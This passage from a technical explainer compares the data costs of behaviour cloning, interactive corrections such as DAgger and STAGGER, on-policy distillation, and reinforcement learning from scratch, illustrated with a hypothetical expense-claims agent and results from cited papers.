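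Much of the earlier pessimism came from the case at the bottom right of the table. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) analyses policies that work like a lookup table and can't apply what they learn in one state to another. Such a learner doesn't know what the expert would do in a state the expert never visited, and in the worst case its loss grows with H². *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action reduces H² to H^1.5, which is smaller by about a factor of five over 30 steps.

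The fast rate also assumes a deterministic expert, and real clerks vary. For an expert who sometimes acts differently in the same state, Foster and colleagues' bound has an additional term of order

√(σ² × log|Π| / n).

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices change the expected future return, added up over the episode. If a clerk sometimes enters the date before the amount and sometimes after it, the outcome is the same, so σ² is zero and the fast rate still applies. If the clerk guesses at account codes, σ can be as large as R. The claims agent would then need about 5,500 demonstrations for the same gap of 0.05, and halving the gap would take four times as many instead of twice as many. In the worst case, no method of learning from the recordings can improve on this square-root rate. Two clerks who code the same expense differently count as one random expert, so it probably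 helps to agree on the codes before recording starts.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about episode length on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. For each, they trained an expert, recorded its behaviour over episodes of various lengths, and trained a clone on the recordings using the log loss. For a given number of episodes, the clone did not fall further behind the expert as the episodes got longer.

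Earlier experiments gave some evidence of this. With 25 expert trajectories on Walker2d, Spencer and colleagues' clone scored an average of 5,349 against the expert's 5,496, and on HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, it scored 4,388 against 4,514. Ant, a four-legged robot, was harder, at 3,353 against 4,186. None of these clones had any pretraining, but the experts were themselves neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, so another network could represent them fairly easily. Spencer and colleagues concluded from these good results that the benchmarks were too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers see in real vehicles.

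### Experts the network cannot copy

The 280 figure holds only if the policy class contains the expert. Otherwise, more demonstrations can't bring the clone's error rate below some minimum. The network may be too small, or the expert may use information the agent never sees. For example, a clerk may remember that a certain employee's taxis go to a client project, and enter a code that nothing on the screen explains. If such cases keep the clone's error rate at one wrong action in 100 steps, and the errors are independent, 26 per cent of 30-step claims will contain at least one error, however many demonstrations are added. Showing the agent the project list might lower that percentage.

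An error of this kind may also take the clone to a state the expert never visits, and then the three-state example applies in full. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) constructs a task with a recovery state that the expert never enters, in which the number of trajectories cloning needs grows in proportion to the horizon. The expert can supply the missing data by correcting the clone.

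Spencer and colleagues think many real applications are milder than that. In these, the network can't copy the expert perfectly, but the expert occasionally visits every kind of state the clone will reach. Suppose the clone visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, and the expert could recover from any single mistake with little added loss. Cloning then loses at most about C × H × ε, where ε is the error rate on the expert's states, instead of H² × ε. A simulator can improve on this without further labels by showing which states the clone reaches, so that training can put more weight on the recordings that resemble them. For expense claims, a simpler way to lower C may be to have the clerk record some claims that start from a half-finished draft with a mistake in it.

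Even a perfect clone only matches its expert. If the clerk gets 95 claims in 100 right, an agent whose accuracy is within 0.05 of the clerk's may get only 90. Throwing out the clerk's failed claims removes some recorded mistakes and might slightly raise the accuracy the agent can reach, but doing much better than the clerk requires another source of information about which claims are right.

### Continuous actions

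The log-loss analysis relies on the clone being able to match the expert exactly most of the time. A click on a named button either matches the clerk's click or doesn't, but a steering angle is a real number, so a clone that is off by a thousandth of a degree has not matched the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that exact matching can be impossible. In its example, a learner sees n exact samples of a function on the interval from 0 to 1. The learner can estimate the function to within an error of order 1/n, but the expected share of points where its estimate is exactly right is zero.

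Those tiny errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in settings that look easy. The expert in their main theorem is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, so the effect of any push dies away quickly. The learner does not know the system's dynamics. Let εₙ be the error that good supervised learning achieves on the expert's own states after n demonstrations. For some problems of this kind, every smooth, deterministic clone has an error in use of at least a constant times

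1.05ᴴ × εₙ,

up to a ceiling. Over 30 steps, 1.05ᴴ is only about 4, but over 300 steps it exceeds 2 million. The theorem covers every method that learns from the recordings alone, including offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded rewards as well.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other system, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate either expert poorly. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, doing nothing or acting at random gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every policy trained on the expert's demonstrations.

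The theorem does not apply to some more elaborate policies. Many robot learners use *action chunking*, in which the robot carries out several predicted actions before taking another observation, or *diffusion policies*, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In the simulations, diffusion policies did better than plain cloning, and running actions in chunks of four or eight improved them further. Plain cloning can also work if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough to cover small deviations. But if the system itself is unstable, some problems lead to exponential growth for every method that learns only from demonstrations.

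This is a worst case, and it doesn't always happen. In Walker2d, the robot's joint torques are continuous, yet its clones performed about as well as the expert. The risk is small for the claims agent even if it clicks at screen coordinates, because a click that is five pixels off should still land on a button 80 pixels wide.

### Video without recorded actions

Screen recordings and videos of people at work are plentiful, but they usually don't include the commands an agent would have to issue. Behaviour cloning needs those commands as its targets, so it can't use such recordings directly.

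A common workaround is an inverse model, which guesses the action from two successive observations. The developer trains it on actions the agent has tried, often in states very different from the expert's. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) points out that its guesses may therefore be wrong in the states that matter. On an expenses form, the guess is often easy. If "Hotel" appears in a field between one frame and the next, someone entered it there. The action is much harder to infer when a script fills in the whole form at once.

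Sun and colleagues' own method replaces the missing actions with practice. It learns one policy for each step, in order. At each step the agent runs the policies it has already learned, tries actions at random and records what it sees next. Training then looks for a policy whose next observations a second model, the discriminator, can't tell from the expert's. The number of trials for each step is of order

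K × log(|Π| |F| / δ) / ε²,

where K is the number of possible actions, F is the set of discriminators and ε is the permitted mismatch. With 50 possible clicks, a million policies, a million discriminators and a mismatch of 0.05, that comes to about 550,000 trials for each of the 30 steps, again without constants.

Sun and colleagues also show that imitating an expert without a record of the expert's actions can take exponentially fewer samples than reinforcement learning without an expert. But the developer needs a system where the agent can make half a million wrong clicks without doing harm. Once the developer has paid for that system, not having to record actions may save little money overall.

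### Measured data curves

Experiments on real robots suggest that the variety of environments and objects matters more than the number of demonstrations. Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 trials for their 2024 paper, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Performance in new places and with new objects followed a rough power law in the number of training environments and objects, so each doubling cut the remaining error by about the same proportion. More demonstrations in the same environment stopped helping after a certain point. Guided by these findings, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to reach a success rate of about 90 per cent on two tasks in unfamiliar settings.

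The policies started from a vision network that already had extensive pretraining on images, so the demonstrations mainly had to teach them to link camera images to arm movements.

Later work fits the same pattern. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, a new tablecloth and different lighting were enough to make policies trained on teleoperated episodes perform worse. For the claims agent, a new environment might mean another department, a foreign currency or a redesigned form, and 280 recordings from one office might cover very few of these.

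In *LIMI* ("Less Is More for Intelligent Agency"), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language-model agent on only 78 demonstrations of software development and research work. The model was GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters. Four PhD students worked through each task with GPT-5 and kept trying until they had a successful run. On AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks of the same general kind, the model's score rose from 45.1 to 73.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 coding examples from another dataset raised it only to 47.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on two other datasets, of 260 and 7,610 examples, lowered the original score.

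The 78 demonstrations were long, averaging 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total, and the longest ran to 152,000. The 10,000 examples they were compared with differed in tasks and source as well as number, so the comparison can't show that fewer examples are better. Xiao and colleagues don't report results for 20 or 500 demonstrations of the same kind, which would help a developer decide when to stop collecting them.

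The gain also seems specific to the benchmark. The paper's example of a user request, for a Gomoku board game built in five stages, closely resembles one of the ten test tasks, so the model may have trained on something very similar to the test. On seven other measures of tool use and programming, the average rose much less, from about 42 to 46 per cent. Without the command-line tools, the gain on those measures shrank to about one point.

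Still, 78 examples changed a very large model's behaviour, probably because of its pretraining. GLM-4.5 could already write code and call tools, and it scored 45 per cent on the benchmark before training on the demonstrations. Under the log-loss bound, 78 demonstrations guarantee a gap of 0.05 only if there are at most about 50 policies to choose from. The analogy is loose, since nobody measured the gap between the model and its teachers, but it is consistent with the idea that pretraining had left a few plausible ways of working and the demonstrations selected one.

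AgentNet's set of desktop recordings was far larger than LIMI's set of demonstrations, but training on it alone produced a weak model. The recordings contained only clicks and keystrokes, whereas LIMI's demonstrations included the model's reasoning, tool calls and recovery from errors, in a form close to the text GLM-4.5 already produced. A company that records clerks at work will get data much more like AgentNet's.

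## When to buy corrections instead of more demonstrations

Demonstrations from a clerk who files claims correctly don't show an agent how to fix a half-wrong form, and collecting more of them mostly adds examples of the correct path. The alternative is to let the agent file claims and ask the clerk what to do in the states the agent reaches. Each of these corrections usually costs more than a demonstrated step, and whether it is worth the extra cost depends mainly on how much damage one mistake can do.

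### How DAgger works

The standard method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). It works in rounds:

1. The expert records some demonstrations, and behaviour cloning fits a first policy.
2. The agent runs this policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
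4. The developer adds the labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In some versions, the expert also controls part of each early run, because a poor first policy can waste time in states that a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which extra laps of demonstrations did not stop the kart from falling off the track. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Each round added about 1,000 labels. At five labels a second, 15 rounds take about 50 minutes of steering, but a clerk who needs 30 seconds per correction would take 125 hours to give as many.

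A second test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to escape one at close range. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. DAgger's Mario got stuck too in the early rounds, but the expert then labelled those states and later policies learned to escape.

### Recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes

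The value of a correction depends on *recoverability*, written μ (mu). It is the most return that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

μ = max [ Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a) ].

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert chooses every later action. The maximum runs over all states and actions, so μ lies between 0 and R.

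Suppose the clerk gets 95 claims in 100 right. If the agent enters a hotel bill as airfare and the clerk then takes over, the clerk will probably notice and change the category, so the chance of a correct claim might fall from 0.95 to 0.93. If the agent instead submits a wrong amount and the system doesn't allow withdrawals, the chance falls to zero.

Because μ is a maximum, a single Submit button can raise it close to 1 even if every other mistake is easy to fix. A company could lower μ by holding submitted claims in a queue where the clerk can recall them, provided the episode has enough steps left to do so.

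Ross and colleagues proved an early version of the result that makes μ useful. If the agent disagrees with the expert on a share ε of steps, measured in the states the agent itself reaches, then

expert's return − agent's return ≤ μ × H × ε.

This follows from taking an episode run entirely by the expert and handing the steps to the agent one at a time. Each of the H handovers reduces the expected total reward by at most μ times the probability that the agent disagrees with the expert at that step. The classical argument for cloning uses R instead of μ, because a clone that leaves the expert's path may never return to it.

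### Why two counts give different answers

This evidence no longer makes corrections look clearly better than demonstrations, because Foster and colleagues removed H from the cloning bound. DAgger's guarantee after n fully labelled episodes is of order μ × H × log|Π| / n, while cloning's is R × log|Π| / n. For a claims agent with μ = 0.1, μ × H is 3 and R is 1, so the guarantee is three times worse for corrected episodes than for demonstrated ones.

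Foster and colleagues also proved that other methods share this weakness of DAgger. They built a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which every step can earn a point and μ is only 1. With or without corrections, no method can guarantee an expected gap smaller than order H / n after n episodes, and cloning already achieves that rate.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* finds that corrections can require less expert labelling than demonstrations, because it counts labelled states instead of episodes. The two results are compatible because, in Foster and colleagues' task, the new paper's method still needs about as many episodes as cloning, but the expert labels only one step in each.

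The agent also learns less from 30 labels on one episode than from one label on each of 30 episodes. If it opens the wrong form at step 4, the other 26 labels may all concern that form, and the agent can't learn from the first of them before it makes the rest of its mistakes. When the expert labels whole episodes, the paper's guarantee is of the same order as cloning's.

### STAGGER and the break-even price

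The method that asks for one label per episode is STAGGER, or state-wise DAgger. In its theoretical form, every policy in the class starts with a weight of 1, and each round has four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode. At every step, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights and takes the action that policy chooses.
2. The algorithm picks one of the H states at random.
3. The expert gives the correct action for that state.
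4. The algorithm multiplies each policy's weight by the probability which that policy gave to the expert's action.

After N rounds, the finished agent begins each episode by choosing one of the N sets of weights at random, and uses it throughout. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expert's return − agent's return ≤ μ × H × (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)) / N.

The proof uses the total weight of the policies, which starts at |Π|. When the weighted mixture gives probability q to the expert's action, the total is multiplied by q. The expert's own policy is in the class and always gives that action probability 1, so its weight stays at 1 and the total never falls below 1. The losses −log q therefore add up to at most log|Π| over all N rounds, which limits the average rate of disagreement to about log|Π| / N. Multiplying by μ × H gives the bound.

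To compare the two methods, let one demonstrated step cost 1 and one correction cost C. The price of N corrections then buys C × N demonstrated steps, or C × N / H whole demonstrations. Leaving out constants and the confidence term, the two guarantees are:

- corrections: μ × H × log|Π| / N
- demonstrations: R × H × log|Π| / (C × N)

Corrections are worth buying when each one costs less than about R / μ times as much as a demonstrated step (C < R / μ).

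With the million policies and 0.05 gap used earlier, cloning needs about 8,300 demonstrated steps. If μ is 0.1, the claims agent needs about 830 corrections, so buying corrections is cheaper if each costs less than ten times as much as a demonstrated step. If μ is 1, it needs about 8,300 corrections, which are unlikely to cost less than the same number of demonstrated steps.

At 50 dollars an hour and AgentNet's pace of 19 seconds a step, 8,300 demonstrated steps cost about 2,200 dollars. At the same hourly rate, 830 corrections cost 350 to 690 dollars if each takes 30 to 60 seconds. The theory treats the 830 agent runs this requires as free, but at 27 cents each they add about 220 dollars. Counting only the labels, corrections are cheaper when μ is below about 0.6 at 30 seconds each, or about 0.3 at 60 seconds.

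However, STAGGER's questions may take longer to answer, because each one starts partway through an unfamiliar claim. If the clerk needs five minutes to understand what has happened by step 20, C rises to 16 and the 830 corrections cost about 3,500 dollars.

The rule is a rough guide because it compares two upper bounds. Foster and colleagues' cloning bound also includes a factor of 8, omitted here, which would favour corrections further. The rule assumes that the expert is deterministic and that the network can copy the expert exactly.

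### Tests on simulated robots

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* compares STAGGER with cloning on four simulated robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D) in episodes of 1,000 steps. A real network has too many possible settings to weight one by one, so the practical version of STAGGER retrains the network on the labels collected so far.

STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several of the tasks with half as many labels. The gains were larger on the harder tasks and small on Ant and Hopper. On Walker2D, the results suggest that corrections could still be worth buying if each corrected step cost three times as much as a demonstrated one. Labelling whole episodes worked much less well on Ant and HalfCheetah, where a bad early run continues to the end and adds many useless states. It often did worse than cloning.

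The experts in these tests were small neural networks with the same architecture as the learners. A network gives the same answer every time and needs no time to read what came before. The experiments therefore measure the value of a perfect correction. A developer still has to find out how long a person takes to give a correction and how often it is right.

### Starting from demonstrations

An untrained agent makes poor use of corrections. WARM-STAGGER, from the same paper, first uses demonstrations to rule out every policy that disagrees with them, then runs STAGGER on the remaining policies. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of demonstrations or corrections alone, and on some tasks it needs far fewer labels than either.

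The paper's example is the task mentioned earlier, in which the expert never enters the recovery state. The agent walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal. Sometimes it moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to the recovery state, a rest area it must learn to leave. STAGGER starts without demonstrations, so its agent keeps falling off the cliff and seldom receives corrections for anything else. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and then needs only a few corrections for the rest area.

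In a simulation with 200 edge states, 200 demonstrated steps covered too few of them, but 800 gave a large saving. On the four robots, the researchers spent an eighth, a quarter or half of the labels on demonstrations. When a correction cost twice as much as a demonstrated step, a suitable mixture of the two did better than either alone. For the claims agent, this suggests recording ordinary claims until it can usually reach the end of the form, and paying for corrections after that.

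Corrections can also help when the expert's behaviour is needlessly hard to copy. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the second action can make up for any first action. Cloning has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the second step. A clerk who sorts receipts into an elaborate order before starting might pose a similar problem if any order would do.

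An expert who knows more than the agent creates a different difficulty. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained policies to assign arriving patients to physicians, using optimisation programs as experts. DAgger helped mainly when the expert had full information, including details of future arrivals that the learner couldn't see. However, an expert that planned for several possible futures produced better policies than the fully informed one. It may therefore be better to have the clerk work only from what's on the agent's screen than to buy corrections from a clerk who uses information the agent doesn't have.

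### People who take over and agents that ask

A person can watch the agent, take over when something goes wrong, and then hand back control. This is more natural than answering 830 isolated questions, which few people would want to do. Each takeover produces a short demonstration that starts from the agent's own mistake. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* notes that such a segment may cost less than separate labels for the same steps. Taking over can also reduce the inconsistencies that arise when people label a recording afterwards, because the person in control sees what each action does before choosing the next.

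The main expense of corrections is paying someone to watch the agent. If a claim takes three minutes and the clerk earns 50 dollars an hour, supervision costs 2.50 dollars per claim. If one claim in ten needs help, each correction costs 25 dollars, and that price rises as the agent improves because the clerk watches more claims for each correction. A clerk who notices a mistake three steps late shows the agent how to recover but doesn't label the action that caused the mistake.

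A person can spend less time watching the agent if it asks for help when it is uncertain. One way to detect uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data and stop the run when they disagree. This fails when the agent is confidently wrong. In the three-state example, the action in every recording is Continue, so the networks may all choose Continue on the wrong form, and the agent then wouldn't ask for help.

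Labellers also make mistakes. At 30 to 60 seconds each, 830 corrections take 7 to 14 hours, and a tired clerk may start to approve whatever the agent did. In the exact form of STAGGER, with deterministic policies, one wrong label permanently reduces the correct policy's weight to zero. A wrong label does less damage to a network trained on all the labels. Foster and colleagues show that if two clerks disagree, the slower square-root rate can be unavoidable even with corrections.

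### A stronger model as the expert

A stronger language model can label every step without getting tired, often for much less than a person would charge. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* to train two small models to fix software bugs. At each turn, either the small model (the student) or the stronger one (the teacher) is picked at random to act, and the teacher is picked less often as training goes on. Whichever one acts, the teacher writes the action it would take, and the student learns to predict it.

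The table gives the percentage of bugs each method fixed on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, on fewer tasks | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
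| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation, the next-best established method, by 17 or 18 tasks. Chance could account for some of that, but the lead appeared at both student sizes. Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in states the student reached. The difference stayed low with DAgger. With cloning, it fell at first and then grew again as training continued, as one would expect if the recordings no longer covered the states the student reached.

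In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student work alone until a randomly chosen turn, then had the teacher finish the job. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the teacher found and fixed it. Because each run continues to the end, unit tests can filter out the failures, which they can't do for a single corrected step. Training then uses only the teacher's part of the successful runs.

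This gave relative improvements of 14 and 13 per cent over ordinary imitation for two sizes of student. The larger student solved 40.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, against 36.4 per cent for an earlier imitation-trained model in the same researchers' evaluation, though its developers had reported 40.2. Keeping only runs that passed the tests was not enough, because some of them contained long loops of repeated file reading, and training on these made the student worse until Lauffer and colleagues removed them.

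*On-policy distillation* goes further and scores every token the student writes. In the version described in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it once and computes the probability it would have given to each token. The score for a token y is

log π_teacher(y) − log π_student(y),

where each probability depends on the text so far. A reinforcement learning update then makes high-scoring tokens more likely. Averaged over the student's own writing, the negative of this score is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. It is zero when the two behave identically. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, and training can use unfinished answers because no final result is needed.

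Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, after cloning on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 more prompts raised the score to 70 per cent. The company estimates that cloning alone would take 9 times as much computation to reach 70 per cent if the teacher's answers already existed, or about 30 times if someone had to generate them. This estimate comes from extending an earlier trend to 2 million prompts, as nobody ran the longer cloning experiment.

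The Qwen3 developers, quoted by Thinking Machines Lab, report that on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per cent in 17,920. In another test, distillation needed 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning to reach the same level. The teacher in that test was the model produced by the reinforcement learning run, so only someone who already has a trained teacher can make this saving.

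On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide, whereas DAgger needs only the teacher's written actions. Distillation can also suffer from a cold start, because a weak student's early runs go wrong quickly and the teacher then scores steps in a hopeless attempt. After 3,000 training samples, Li and colleagues' distilled student solved 13 per cent of a 100-task subset, against 20 per cent for the DAgger student, whose teacher had kept more of its runs from going wrong.

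*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that on-policy distillation succeeds only if the student and teacher have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover. A teacher with higher benchmark scores than the student may lack such abilities and so teach it little.

The student can also learn the teacher's faults. Thinking Machines Lab calls its score "unhackable", but only in the sense that a good score means behaviour the teacher would favour. If the teacher treats airport parking as a vehicle cost when the company books it as travel, the student will get a perfect score for repeating that mistake on every parking claim.

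## Why reinforcement learning from scratch needs so many episodes

Demonstrations, corrections and distillation all need a teacher that can supply the right action. Reinforcement learning only needs a way to score the result, but an agent that starts with random weights faces two problems that imitation avoids. It has to find good behaviour through its own attempts (*exploration*) and work out which of its actions led to the score (*credit assignment*).

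### One score for thirty actions

A demonstration of a 30-step claim with ten options at every step can convey up to about 100 bits of information, whereas a pass/fail score conveys at most one.

REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods, makes every action in a successful episode more likely. If the agent opened the help page for no reason during a correct claim, training reinforces that click too. Pointless clicks turn up about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects cancel, but only over many claims. Suppose choosing one menu instead of another raises the chance of a correct claim from 50 to 52 per cent. A standard statistical test would take roughly 10,000 claims with each menu to detect the difference reliably.

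Value-based methods speed this up by learning a forecast of the final return, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After every step, training moves the forecast towards

r + max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for that step, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. Once the agent has learned that claims usually succeed from the review page, any action that leads to that page gets credit immediately. But until some episode has earned a reward, there is no credit to pass back.

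### The combination lock

Suppose a lock takes 30 digits in a row, opens for only one sequence and gives no sign of progress. An agent that guesses at random among the 10³⁰ possible sequences needs 10³⁰ attempts on average. At a million attempts a second, this would take about two million times the age of the universe, whereas one demonstration would show the agent the whole sequence.

A better algorithm can't help much, because each failure rules out one sequence of actions and gives no information about the others. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* for a tree with two choices at each of H steps and a reward at the end of only one path. Any method needs a number of episodes proportional to 2ᴴ to get within half a point of the best return with probability 0.9. With A choices per step, the number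 grows as Aᴴ.

Few real tasks are this bad. An expense form, for example, can be filled in correctly in many different orders, and the system may reject some mistakes at once. But milder versions are common. In the Atari game Freeway, the player scores only by crossing a road, and *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports that a random agent is almost certain not to do so within the benchmark's budget. Its developers made the agent's choices much less random in that game to stop it wandering back and forth. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), Hosu and Rebedea started episodes of Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two of the hardest Atari games, from points that human players had reached.

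### What it is worth to recognise a state

Now suppose the lock has a display that shows whether the digits so far are correct. The agent is still rewarded only for opening the lock, but it can tell, for example, that it has reached position 12 and has already tried the digits 0 to 4 there. If it always returns to the furthest correct position and tries a new digit, it needs at most ten attempts per position, or 300 in all.

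The display is useless to an agent that keeps choosing digits at random, which would still need about 10³⁰ attempts. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this sort of undirected exploration can take exponentially long. Their own method relies on *optimism*, which means treating an action as good until there is evidence that it isn't:

1. The agent counts how often each action has led from one state to another.
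2. Working backwards from the last step, it uses the counts to estimate the return of each action, and adds a bonus that shrinks as it tries the action more often. An untried action gets the highest possible return.
3. It runs an episode, always taking the action with the highest total, and updates the counts.

The agent does well if the optimistic estimate is right, and otherwise learns about a part of the task it knew little about.

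### The best possible rate

For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, theorists have derived the *minimax* rate, the number of episodes the best method needs on the hardest problem of that size. Azar and colleagues measure *regret*, the total return lost during learning compared with the best policy. When the reward at each step is at most 1 and the total number of steps T is large enough, their method's regret is of order √(HSAT). Since K episodes contain T = KH steps, the average loss per episode is H√(SA / K). Setting this equal to the permitted gap ε gives K = H²SA / ε².

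That formula applies to returns of up to H. The claims agent's return is at most 1, so a gap of 0.05 is a much looser target, and rescaling removes a factor of H². The rate also depends on whether an action's effect in a given state can change from step to step. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| | Same effects at every step | Effects can change between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Return of up to H | H²SA / ε² | H³SA / ε² |
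| Return of up to 1 | SA / ε² | HSA / ε² |

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves that no method can beat these rates. S × A is the number of state-action pairs, any of which might be the best choice. If an action's effects can change between steps, the agent has to learn each step separately, which adds a factor of H. The 1/ε² factor comes from chance, as in the menu example, so halving the gap takes four times as many episodes, compared with twice as many for cloning a deterministic expert.

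The proof uses a problem equivalent to finding one biased coin among many fair ones. The agent starts in a waiting room, chooses when to leave, follows a branching path to one of many rooms, and takes one action there. A coin toss then sends it to either a good place, where it receives reward, or a bad place, where it receives none. The coin is fair except for one combination of leaving time, room and action, which gives a 1/2 + ε chance of reaching the good place. There are about H × S × A combinations, each episode tests only one, and it takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell the biased coin from a fair one. With too few tosses, the results would look almost the same whether or not the agent had found the right combination. If the leaving time makes no difference, there are only about S × A combinations to test.

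Suppose the expense system has 1,000 distinguishable screens with 50 possible clicks on each, and the permitted gap is 0.05. The rate works out to 20 million claims if a click's effects are the same at every step, and 600 million if they can change between steps. At 27 cents an attempt, 20 million claims would cost $5.4 million.

Even that may be optimistic. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) shows that a longer task adds almost nothing to the number of episodes needed if the total reward per episode is at most 1 and the effects of actions don't change during the task. But its guarantee includes another term, S²A / ε, which comes to a billion claims here and becomes minor only when ε is well below 1/S.

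A predictable system should be easier to learn, and on a web form the same click on the same screen usually has the same effect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, give a method that achieves the rate for changing effects at every value of ε, and show that it does better when the environment is nearly deterministic. With no randomness, their bound falls from 600 million claims to about 30 million.

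A fair comparison with imitation requires the clone to learn every screen separately too. There are 50¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign one of 50 clicks to each of 1,000 screens, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 3,900. The cloning bound is therefore 3,900 / 0.05, or 78,000 demonstrations. That is about 250 times fewer than 20 million, a large reduction but much smaller than the one for the lock.

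### When there are too many states to list

A real screen has far more than 1,000 versions. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) points out that noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board already has 3²⁵ states, about 850 billion. An expense form with three four-digit amounts has a trillion possible states.

The agent then has to apply what it learns on one screen to others. Usually a network turns each screen into a list of numbers, called features or a representation, and a simple formula turns those into forecasts or actions. Du and colleagues show that a good representation isn't enough on its own. They give each state in their tree a random list of features. If the lists are long enough, any two are nearly unrelated, so for any path there is a linear formula that forecasts a return near 1 for that path and near 0 for the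 others. The features can express the right answer wherever the reward is, but they don't indicate where it is, so the agent still has to search an exponential number of paths, even if it knows exactly where every action leads and only the reward is unknown.

Even if a linear formula over the features can pick the best action in every state, reinforcement learning can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the task or the number of features, whichever is smaller. Behaviour cloning with the same features needs only a polynomial number of demonstrations.

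Du and colleagues list several conditions under which earlier work had found efficient methods:

- The environment is deterministic and a linear formula predicts the best achievable return exactly. An approximate formula may not be enough.
- The features describe accurately where each action leads, as well as what it earns.
- The problem has a low *Bellman rank*, which roughly means that a few numbers can describe the errors in the agent's forecasts. This holds when many screens stand for a few underlying situations. A trillion versions of the expense form might come down to a few dozen, such as "date missing" or "ready to submit".
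- Training can start from states that cover the ones a good policy would visit.

Most of these conditions are hard to check in advance for a neural network. The last is the easiest to arrange, for example by starting some practice claims from half-finished forms. A pretrained model may already reach useful states without help.

### The formal gap between imitation and reinforcement learning

*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) uses another binary tree to measure the advantage of having an expert. Each path ends in a cost drawn at random from an unknown distribution, and the agent wants the path with the lowest average cost. The tree has S states, about a billion if it has 30 levels. After N episodes, any reinforcement learning method has a regret of at least order √(SN). Imitation can keep its regret to order ln S, however many episodes it runs.

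The expert tells the agent the expected final cost of going left and of going right at each branch. If going left has the lower expected cost at the first branch, the agent never has to explore the right half of the tree, and each later answer halves the part left to search. Ignoring constants, reaching an average loss of 0.05 per episode takes about 400 episodes with the expert and 400 billion without.

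This result requires an optimal expert who can give the expected outcome of each action in the states the agent reaches, so a recording of the expert is not enough. A clerk can say which button to press, but probably can't say that one button leads to a correct claim 93 per cent of the time and another 91 per cent. The developer could estimate those figures by having the clerk finish the claim repeatedly from that point, but each repetition would take nearly as much work as a complete demonstration. With these unbiased but noisy estimates, the bound rises to a few million episodes, still far below 400 billion.

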